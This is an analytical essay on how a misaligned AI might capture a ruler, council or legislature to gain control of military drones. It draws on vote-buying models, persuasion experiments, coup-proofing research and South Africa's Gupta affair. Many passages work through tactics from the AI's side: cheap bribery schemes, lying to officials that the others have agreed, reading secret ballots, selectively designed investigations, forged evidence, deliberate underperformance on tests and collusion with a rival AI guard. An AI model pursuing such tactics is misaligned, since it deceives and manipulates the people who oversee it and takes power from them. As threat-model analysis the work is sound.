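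Fehrler and Schneider's *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019) gives an example in which two buyers compete for the votes of seven legislators who hardly care about the result. The second buyer will spend up to 60. If the first buyer pays only four legislators, the second needs to win back just one, so the first must pay each of the four 61, or 244 in total. If the first buyer pays all seven, the second has to win back four, so the first can keep a majority out of the second's reach by paying each legislator 15 or 16, or only 109 in total.

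Buying extra votes is less worthwhile when legislators strongly dislike the proposal, because the buyer must pay each one enough to overcome that dislike. If the dislike is strong enough and the rival buyer weak enough, a bare majority is cheapest. Fehrler and Schneider had 162 students in Zurich play the two buyers, while a computer voted for the legislators. The students bought larger majorities when the legislators were less opposed, as the theory predicts, but they often bought more or fewer votes than predicted. In one case where votes were expensive but the first buyer could still have made a profit, about a third of first buyers offered nothing.

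*Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) uses a model of this kind to compare constitutions. Its "hurdle factor" is the budget the first buyer needs, expressed as a multiple of the opponent's budget. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) gives a factor of 1.5 for a three-member committee with majority voting. The first buyer offers each member half of the opponent's budget, so the opponent would have to spend its entire budget to win the two members it needs.

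The factor is 1 for one ruler. It is 1.8 for a majority of nine officials, because the first buyer has to offer each of the nine a fifth of the opponent's budget. If all nine must agree, the factor is 9. When a proposal has to pass several chambers, their factors add up, but someone who wants to block it only has to buy the cheapest chamber.

Myerson and Diermeier also find that a constitution affects how a legislative chamber organises itself. If the president has a veto or the legislature has two chambers, a chamber has reason to create its own veto holders or require supermajorities. A single chamber has more reason to hand power to a leader. An AI dealing with a one-chamber parliament might therefore need to approach only the leader, even if the parliament has hundreds of members.

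The hurdle factor protects a government only if someone is bidding against the AI, because it multiplies the opponent's budget, which is zero if no opponent knows about the plan.

### How to buy a committee for three dollars

When only one outsider is offering bribes, a committee can be cheaper to bribe than a single person. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can pay more for decisive votes than for other votes may control a committee at no cost. A longer version of the paper (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space and a developer who needs two of their votes to build on it.

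Say that each neighbour would lose $10,000 if the sale went through. The developer promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, plus another $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour can reason through the possibilities as follows:

- If both of the others vote no, the sale fails whatever he does, so he might as well take the dollar.
- If both of the others vote yes, the sale goes through whatever he does, so he might as well take the dollar.
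- If the others split, his yes vote costs him $10,000 and earns him $10,001.

Each neighbour is better off voting yes in every case, so all three do. Since the sale would have passed even if any one of them had voted no, no vote was decisive, and the developer pays $3 for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. If one neighbour had made the decision alone, the developer would have had to pay him a little over $10,000.

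The scheme works for a committee of any size under any voting rule except unanimity, which makes every yes vote decisive and forces the developer to pay all three neighbours in full. The neighbours can't protect themselves just by promising each other to vote no, because each still gains by breaking the promise. They would need an enforceable agreement, such as a fine for voting yes. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties can enforce such agreements among legislators.

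He also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity after it hears the offers. That always ends nearly free capture, but if the switch needs everyone's consent, the developer can prevent it by paying just one neighbour $10,000. If any single member can force the switch, the developer must pay all three in full. Every member would then in effect hold a veto, and the committee would be as easy to obstruct as the council of nine that an AI had an 87 percent chance of blocking.

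An AI would have some trouble using the scheme as Dal Bó describes it. The neighbours have to believe that the developer would pay the $10,000. Dal Bó assumes that she can commit to paying, perhaps because she has a reputation for keeping promises. He accepts that such complex offers may cause more argument than simple ones. Members may also think it wrong to take any bribe. In Peru, Montesinos still had to pay most of his recruits in Congress thousands of dollars a month.

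A simpler offer, which pays for a yes vote whether or not it is decisive, can also be cheap. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies this offer when no member knows exactly how much the others dislike the proposal. Suppose each member's loss if the proposal passes is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000. A member accepts a bribe if it is larger than his loss multiplied by the chance that his vote is decisive. Paying more members makes any one vote less likely to be decisive, so each will accept less.

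A buyer who pays only two members of a three-member committee has to give them $10,000 each to be certain of winning. If she pays all three, just under $3,000 each is enough, or about $8,900 in total. The total is this low even though Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that the members settle on the voting pattern that is worst for the buyer. One ruler with the same range of possible losses would cost $10,000. By the same formula, a council of nine would cost about $13,000, which is only 30 percent more than one ruler and far less than the $50,000 needed to buy five members outright.

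These bargaining models assume that members know what they are voting for, but their logic suggests that an AI could combine bargaining with deception. It could talk to each official separately and tell each one that the others have already agreed. Officials who believed this would expect the drone order to pass anyway and might settle for a small favour.

### Secret ballots and public votes

Dal Bó's developer has to see how each neighbour voted to know whose vote was decisive, and a secret ballot prevents this. She can still promise a reward if the sale goes through, but then she has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, which raises her cost from $3 to about $20,000. With nine voters, she would have to compensate five.

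A secret ballot doesn't protect against vote buying if the buyer can find out how officials voted. An AI that ran the voting software, or that officials used to draft their private messages, might be able to do this. The officials and the public would still think the votes were secret, while the AI could pay for decisive votes as it could in an open vote.

Public votes protect a committee differently, by making members accountable for how they vote. Let *L* be what each of three members loses if a bad proposal passes, and *A* what a member loses when the public blames him for it, for instance his seat. If votes are public, the buyer has to pay the smaller of 2(*L* + *A*) and 3*A*. If votes are secret, the public can blame only the committee as a whole, and the buyer has to pay 2(*L* + *A*).

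When *L* is $10,000 and *A* is $2,000, capturing the committee costs the buyer $6,000 if votes are public and $24,000 if they are secret. When *A* is $30,000, it costs $80,000 either way. Public voting is then better, because voters can see which members backed the bad proposal and remove only those members.

Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless the pressure on members is both strong and well informed. Misled voters may reward a legislator for supporting a bad proposal, which makes *A* negative. If an AI could persuade the public to let it run the drones, every public vote would be cheaper to buy. A government can also spend money in members' districts so that constituents forgive the vote, and an AI that helped allocate public budgets could do the same.

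### Which institutions follow which rule

Courts with several judges and the committees that set interest rates usually decide by simple majority, like the council of nine, but they differ in whether their votes are public. When Dal Bó wrote in 2004, the European Central Bank and Germany's Bundesbank kept votes secret, and their board members represented countries or regions that might press them for favours. The Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve made votes public. Dal Bó considers this pattern sensible because people who set interest rates should not have to answer to their home regions.

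The US Congress works more like a body that needs a supermajority than one that needs a simple majority, because a bill has to pass two chambers and survive a possible presidential veto. Dal Bó cites an estimate that this amounts to requiring about 60 percent. In Canada, most constitutional amendments since 1982 have required the agreement of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population. Le Breton and colleagues calculate that a buyer who wanted to pass an amendment would need three times the opponent's budget.

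The UN Security Council is close to the bottom row of the table. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. To pass one against an opponent, the first buyer must offer each permanent member the opponent's whole budget and each of the other ten members a seventh of it, which gives a hurdle factor of about 6.4. To block one, she only needs to match the opponent's budget. The old Polish parliament and the weapons convention that works by consensus go further by letting any member block a decision.

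Bodies in which any one person can stop a machine are harder to find. The US Senate's draft rules come close, because they would require that operators be able to halt an autonomous weapon. But each operator could halt only the weapon in front of them, so an AI that managed thousands of drones could lose one and still control the rest.

Some legislatures approve money for only a year at a time, and a similar rule would suit an AI that controls weapons. Its authority could lapse every year unless a majority of the nine officials renewed it. The AI would then need to win a vote each year to keep its authority, rather than only block a shutdown. At *p* = 0.2, its chance of surviving the first vote against the council's wishes would be 2 percent, compared with 87 percent when a shutdown needs everyone's consent. Renewal should not require unanimity, because a foreign power could then disarm the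 state by capturing one official.

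## How far AI can move one particular decision-maker

Nobody knows how likely an AI is to capture a given ruler or official. The best available evidence on how persuasive AI has become comes from experiments measuring how far chatbots can shift ordinary people's opinions, mostly in a single conversation. Changing someone's opinion about rent control is very different from getting a ruler or official to order the handover of an army's drones.

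### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points relative to a control group.

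Training and instructions had the largest effects. Post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In one version, a second model predicted which of at least twelve draft replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence worked 27 percent better than just telling it to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that building a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points.

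Personalisation added just 0.43 points on average. This suggests that a good general argument works about as well as a tailored one, which counts against the view that an AI could capture a ruler by learning what motivates him. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

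The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 16 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

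### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections and published them in Nature in 2025. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

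The effects were much larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) than in the United States, with the chatbots moving opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard so much about both candidates. If so, a ruler's opinion of his own generals might be harder to move than a citizen's opinion of a tax proposal.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained when researchers contacted participants weeks later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

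Newer models have been more persuasive than professional campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a chat with an AI, compared with 13.5 points after a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling the models to use more facts made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11, so the best prompting strategy depends on the model.

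### AI against expert persuaders

A ruler already has people trying to persuade him, so it matters whether an AI is more persuasive than they are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, although results varied widely between studies.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stronger test, which set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two studies, none was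 more persuasive than the AI was on average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A ruler who insists on one-page briefings or prefers to discuss matters in person might remove much of the AI's advantage.

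The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

The experts in this study tried to persuade online survey participants. None of these experiments tested persuasion on a head of government, a judge or a legislator.

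### From opinions to signatures and money

An AI that wants the drone order needs the ruler to sign it, and changing the ruler's opinion may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

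The methods that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the cause, but it increased signing mostly among people who already did.

This suggests that a ruler's initial opinion of the drone order matters a great deal. A ruler who already likes the idea of putting all his drones under a single AI, but keeps delaying, may only need to be persuaded to act, while one who thinks it is dangerous has to change his mind first.

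Experiments with money give mixed results. In the study of expert persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 percent of the bonus, compared with 7 percent for professional fundraisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split real lottery winnings with advice from ChatGPT, advice from another person or no advice. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The results may differ because the fundraising AI was trying to get donations, while the advisers were there to discuss the decision.

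An AI can also pursue a goal that it hides from the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. The researchers had not told the chatbots which tactics to use.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both whether a model can manipulate people and whether it tends to try, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Most persuasion experiments assign the AI a position to argue, so they cannot show how often it would try to manipulate someone without being told to.

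### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A ruler would use an AI adviser for months or years. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes the closest experiment to that. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

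Eight weeks of hidden persuasion would change the vote on a basic income proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study changed the vote by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom brought up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. An AI that plans a country's defence would not have this problem, because the ruler would consult it about drones constantly.

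But the mentions that did reach people had little effect. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the biased chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it after the study, although they used it no less during the eight weeks.

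An AI defence adviser has less need to hide that it is arguing for something, because a ruler who asks what to do about the border expects a recommendation with reasons. The AI would have to hide why it favours the plan, which is easier than hiding that it favours one. In this respect it is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden campaign.

The effects of persuasion also fade over months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks. But in the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A brief change of mind might be enough for the drone order, since the ruler has to sign only once, but keeping him from regretting it would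 take further persuasion. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys gave no clear sign that hidden persuasion built up over time, though they covered only eight weeks, which is short compared with a reign.

### Average shifts and individual people

If an AI moves opinions by ten points on average, it may have moved everyone by ten points, or one person in five by fifty points and the rest not at all. The difference might not matter to someone trying to win an election, but it matters a lot to someone trying to capture one ruler, because the second pattern would leave four out of five rulers' opinions unchanged.

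Some studies also report how many people changed sides. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with Americans who held views that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After three rounds of messages, 34 percent of those given no warning about the chatbot had completely reversed their view. In the study of expert persuaders, 48 percent of people who at first opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

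These figures could be much higher than *p*, the chance of capturing an official. A survey participant loses nothing by changing an answer about tax cuts, and some people give a different answer the second time even if nobody has persuaded them. A ruler who signs the drone order could lose his country, so his *p* could be far lower, and it would differ from one ruler to the next. The difference matters because if *p* were 48 percent, a council that decides by majority would be barely safer than a single ruler.

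An average is more useful for predicting what happens to a legislature. Suppose each of 100 legislators would vote for the drone order if their support for it were above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Forty-two are above that line, and another ten are between 41 and 50. If an AI raises everyone's support by ten points, the order passes with 52 votes. The same ten points would win over a ruler who started at 45 but leave one who started at 20 far from signing. A large legislature usually has some members near the line, but with one ruler the result depends on where he starts.

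Tailored persuasion depends on differences between people, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out. If everyone responds to the same arguments, knowing the target adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small personalisation effect as a sign that people respond fairly similarly. That would favour an AI trying to persuade a legislature, since it could make much the same case to every member.

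AI can move many people in the same direction without trying to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six models that had no instructions to take a side. About 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts tended to go the same way as those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it with one another, which suggests that much of the influence was ordinary learning. But the six models also had similar effects, so legislators who consult different models might still shift in the same direction, and a misaligned AI could use that shift if it happened to suit the AI's goals.

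### What years of access to one person could add

The experiments on personalisation gave the AI very little information about each person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it had at most a person's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had advised a ruler for ten years would know whom he distrusts, what he is ashamed of and which arguments have worked on him before. The small effect of personalisation in the experiments is therefore weak evidence about how far such an AI could persuade him.

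A single person gives an AI few chances to learn by trial and error. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train the model that chose the most persuasive replies. A ruler who talked to his AI adviser once a day for ten years would produce fewer than 4,000. The AI could learn general methods from other people, but it would have to discover his particular weaknesses from this small sample. A clumsy experiment might also make him suspicious.

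Flattery could help an AI keep a ruler's attention. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50 percent more than people did. Participants trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. An AI adviser that kept asking an isolated ruler about himself might also become his confidant. In a 28-day trial described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 43 percent of chats turned to emotional support when the researchers assigned personal topics, compared with about 10 percent when people chose their own.

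But flattery and persuasion can conflict. An AI that agrees with everything the ruler thinks will not change his mind about the drones. It would have to agree with him on most things and try to persuade him only on the few that mattered to it. Flattery may also do less damage than people fear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably flattering model still made people's choices more accurate on average. It also made people more confident in their choices, which would be a problem if the advice were bad.

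A more serious danger is that the AI could control what the ruler believes is happening, partly by choosing which evidence to show him. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a task in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers. Someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers", when it is really "any rising numbers", will never find the mistake if the AI shows only 2, 4, 6 and 8. People using an ordinary GPT model became more confident as they went on. People shown random numbers instead saw examples that did not fit their guess.

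*A Rational Analysis* assumes a user who reasons perfectly but does not know that someone has selected the evidence, so he is misled. An AI can gain influence even over a ruler who knows the evidence has been selected. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about how to influence someone by choosing what information they get.

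Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his generals are plotting, and he will sign the drone order if that chance reaches 50 percent. With no further information, he refuses. With a perfect investigation, he signs only when there is a plot, which is 20 percent of the time. The AI instead designs an investigation that always raises the alarm when there is a plot, and also does so in a quarter of the cases when there is none. The chance of an alarm is then

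0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

Half of those alarms are real, so when the ruler hears one, he is right to put the chance of a plot at 50 percent. He signs 40 percent of the time, twice as often as he would with perfect information. The AI has not lied to him, and he may even know how often its alarms are false.

An AI willing to forge evidence could influence a ruler even more, provided he trusted it. Having one target helps most here, because the AI can spend years building a consistent false picture for one person, fitting each report to what he already believes. To deceive a legislature in the same way, it would have to keep its story consistent among hundreds of people who compare notes and have their own sources. The persuasion experiments did not test this kind of deception, because participants could check an AI's claims about immigration or the minimum wage against outside sources.

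### Why a ruler might still refuse

A warning can weaken an AI's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed some of their 2,144 participants a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing political party. The strongest version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, cut persuasion by 28 percent. The share who completely reversed their views fell from 34 to 22 percent. Participants who saw a warning also wrote more and argued back more.

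Most of the AI's effect survived the warning, but a ruler is likely to hear more than one. His security chief, his relatives and the general who stands to lose the drones have reasons to tell him that the AI serves a foreign company or a rival. Harari's paranoid dictator might believe them more readily than he believed the AI. The same warning also made participants less supportive of politicians who use AI to gather information on policy, so a ruler might have political reasons to avoid relying on AI.

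The ruler also has to take part in the conversation. Participants in these studies had agreed to chat, usually for pay, and an AI cannot make a head of state do the same. Some rulers will read nothing longer than a page, and others will have an aide use the AI for them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI was more persuasive than strangers but might not be more persuasive than people the listener knows and trusts. A ruler who has relied on the same two friends for thirty years may care little about an AI's advice.

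If the ruler refuses, the AI has nobody else to ask, whereas in a legislature it could give up on stubborn members and look for others who are easier to persuade. It must wait for him to change his mind, help replace him, or find a way around him. For example, it could try to influence the two friends, who may be less well guarded and could argue for the drone order in their own words when they talk to him.

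## Who notices a capture and who can undo it

Suppose the AI has captured someone with the power to sign the drone order, and that person has signed it. The AI has not yet taken over, because people may notice the capture and reverse it. Rulers have long feared treacherous advisers, and political scientists have studied how rulers protect themselves.

### Why insecure rulers hire mediocre advisers

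Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain one defence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, the ruler's enemies ask his adviser to help them. The adviser gains if he joins a plot that succeeds, and the ruler punishes him if he joins one that fails. An able adviser is better at telling which plots would succeed, so he is more dangerous to employ.

Suppose three plots in ten would succeed with the adviser's help, and he would gain as much from a successful plot as he would lose from a failed one. If he cannot tell the plots apart, he never joins one, because most of them fail. If he judges every plot correctly, he joins all those that would succeed, and the ruler falls three times in ten. Betrayal becomes worthwhile when he judges more than 70 percent of plots correctly. At 80 percent, a plot he expects to succeed with his help would do so about 63 percent of the time, so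 he joins.

The stronger a ruler's enemies are, the less accurate his adviser must be for him to be safe. If 45 percent of plots would succeed, he is safe only with an adviser who is right at most 55 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If 5 percent would succeed, he can safely employ one who is right 95 percent of the time.

Promises and threats are of limited help to the ruler, because the adviser knows that he will get a reward only if the ruler keeps his word, and a punishment only if the ruler survives to carry it out. Sonin calls this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), which means it gives a rough idea of what happens but is little use for precise forecasts.

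Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, looks instead at subordinates' prospects if the ruler fell. A talented finance minister might find work under the next regime, while a mediocre one who owes his position to the present ruler has more reason to keep him in power.

### Whether a ruler can make the same trade with an AI

Nobody has tested these models on AI advisers, so what follows is inference. A ruler could choose a less capable AI. If it were misaligned, it would be more likely to act at the wrong time and get caught, which would at least warn him.

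But the trade works in Egorov and Sonin's model because the adviser is afraid of failing. A misaligned AI might lose its chance to pursue its goals if the ruler switched it off. But if it expected him to replace it with a newer model next year anyway, it would have little to lose. In the example above, an adviser who loses nothing by failing joins every plot, and three in ten succeed however good or bad his judgment is, so choosing a less able adviser gives the ruler no protection.

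An AI might also be able to take power without relying on anyone else's plot. Gehlbach, a political scientist, is working with two colleagues on a newer model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace the dictator. An AI that already managed the army would be in the right-hand man's position, and it would not need the next ruler to give it a job.

The ruler may find it hard to judge how capable his AI is. He can watch a minister's mistakes for twenty years, but an AI could deliberately do badly on his tests, and its developer could make it much more capable with one update. Choosing a weak system would also be risky. The skill that helps an AI work out when it could seize the drones also helps it plan the defence of a border, so a ruler who gives up that skill may lose a war to a neighbour who keeps it.

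### Security services that watch one another

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's security chief, nearly overthrew the government. His plot was poorly organised and had little political support, but he ran the country's only security agency. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) presents this as a cautionary tale. Iraq's rulers afterwards created several agencies and kept reshuffling them.

Saudi Arabia and Syria similarly had security agencies with overlapping duties that watched the army and one another and reported to the ruler separately. The rulers also built second armies to balance the regular ones. Quinlivan compares this arrangement to a market with several sellers of security and a single buyer. If one agency missed a plot or joined it, another could win favour by reporting it.

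Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. His hardest test came after he fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus. In February 1984 Asad brought special forces and part of an armoured division into the city to support his Republican Guard. The standoff lasted more than a month, until Rifaat accepted his brother's authority at a meeting. Asad later sent Rifaat abroad and reduced his force.

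This protection makes an army worse at fighting. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave its newest tanks to units it was holding back rather than to the divisions that led the attack. Iraq's chief of staff said the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Rulers who fear a coup also tend to ban joint operations and stop their services from talking to one another, according to Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt*. So two agencies might each hold half the evidence of a capture and never combine it.

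De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested the strategy with sixteen case studies and data on many countries' security forces. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who balanced the army with other forces. But those rulers did not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, adds that a coup is more likely to turn into civil war when an armed rival force exists. It also notes that De Bruin cannot rule out that the extra attempts occur because rulers create new forces when they are already in danger.

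*The Myth of Coup-proofing* reaches a more sceptical conclusion, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It finds that coup-proofing gives rulers more time in power but leaves the risk of a coup high.

### Rival AI systems as guards

A ruler might have one company's AI manage the drones and another's look for signs of betrayal, much as Forethought suggests. De Bruin's research indicates this may not be enough. She finds that rival forces defeat coups mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist, and much less because plotters struggle to coordinate. A presidential guard, for example, fights because the new regime might disband it.

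If the second AI is honest, it will report the first because its developers trained it to. If it is also misaligned, it might still resist a coup if the winner would switch it off afterward, or it might accept a share of power. Human security chiefs find such a deal hard to make because they seldom meet and either could report the other. Two AI systems on one network could negotiate in seconds, unless the ruler had cut the connection between them.

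The ruler would also have to decide which AI system to believe. He can investigate two generals who accuse each other of treason by searching their houses and questioning their staff. But if one AI reports that another has hidden instructions in the drones' software, he needs an expert to check, and by then his remaining experts may rely on one of the two systems. He could turn both off if he could still defend the country without them.

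### Why bad news reaches a ruler late

People around a ruler often have good reasons to keep quiet, even when rivalry between services is meant to keep him informed. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report record harvests to Mao Zedong. The government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million, and took grain from the villages as if the reports were true. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

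In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter to other leaders, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The dismissal removed a colleague who was willing to tell Mao bad news and gave other officials another reason to withhold it.

It is hard to measure how badly rulers are misinformed. Luis Martínez, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so real growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. Some of those rulers may have known the true figures and lied to everyone else, so this is evidence of false reporting but only indirect evidence that the rulers themselves were misinformed.

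AI could help here by using evidence that fear of the ruler doesn't distort, such as satellite images of an empty granary. But much of what an AI learns about a country comes from people who are afraid. The political scientist Eddie Yang, who studied AI for Chinese censorship, argues that citizens under repression hide their views, which gives the state's AI poor training data. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace similarly expect AI trained on a regime's own distorted information to confirm its leaders' mistakes.

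Neither argument assumes that the AI is misaligned. If it were, and tried to keep doubts about the drone order from the ruler, frightened officials might help it by staying silent. For example, a technician might notice that the drones have begun to ignore certain commands. To report this, she would have to tell the ruler that an order he signed was a mistake and that his favourite adviser deceived him. If he dismissed the last person who said such a thing, she may decide that the problem is a software fault and not report it.

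### How South Africa removed a captured president

South Africa has independent courts, a free press, an elected parliament that can remove the president, and a Public Protector who investigates misconduct in government, all of which Mao's China lacked. These institutions all had a chance to act when people began to claim that three businessmen, the brothers Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, were influencing President Jacob Zuma. The claims first arose in 2011, according to Daily Maverick's *When politics collides with constitutional responsibilities of oversight* (2021). DW's *How the Guptas 'captured' South Africa* (2016) reports that three of Zuma's children had worked for companies linked to the Guptas. The brothers denied any wrongdoing.

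The president was worth influencing because he chose the ministers, and ministers had a large say over who ran the state's companies. In December 2015 Zuma dismissed his finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and appointed Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. The currency fell sharply, bankers and party leaders protested, and after four days Zuma replaced van Rooyen with Pravin Gordhan. Three months later the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the Guptas had offered him Nene's post before Nene lost it, and that he had refused.

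The governing African National Congress (ANC) at first protected Zuma. On 8 September 2016 it defeated an opposition motion for a parliamentary investigation by 169 votes to 103. The State Capture Commission, an official inquiry, later concluded in *State Capture Established* that the ANC's large majority had allowed it to control parliament's oversight of the government.

The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, was harder to stop. Her 355-page report came out on 2 November 2016, after a court ordered its release. City Press' *Judicial inquiry to probe red flags in incomplete state capture report* (2016) notes that the report raised red flags but made no adverse findings, because her office could not complete the work. She instructed Zuma to appoint a judicial inquiry within 30 days and, because it would be investigating him, to accept a judge chosen by the chief justice. Wolf's *The Remedial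 Action of the "State of Capture" Report in Perspective* (2017) explains that the Constitutional Court had already held that such instructions were binding.

Zuma challenged the instruction in court and lost. He formally established the commission in January 2018, after almost fifteen months instead of 30 days. In the meantime he stayed in office, and in March 2017 he dismissed both Gordhan and Jonas. When a capture is slow to correct, the captured leader can use the time to remove the people correcting it.

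On 23 May 2017 a parliamentary committee decided to hold its own enquiry into the state companies, and within days newspapers began publishing a large collection of leaked Gupta emails. That August, Zuma survived a vote of no confidence by 198 votes to 177. The opposition had 151 seats, so at least 26 ANC members must have voted against their own president. The secret ballot let them do so safely.

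The ANC finally removed him for reasons that were partly its own. In December 2017 it narrowly elected Cyril Ramaphosa as party leader, and the party's leadership then told Zuma to go. He resigned in February 2018 with another vote of no confidence approaching, about seven years after the first claims. (Peru's Fujimori fell about two months after the first bribery tape appeared on television.)

The commission sat for nearly four years under Judge Raymond Zondo and delivered its final volume in June 2022. It concluded that state capture had occurred, with the rail and ports company Transnet as a leading example. It also described how a new head arrived at the tax service, experienced staff lost their jobs and the units that enforced compliance were broken up.

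### What the correction did not repair

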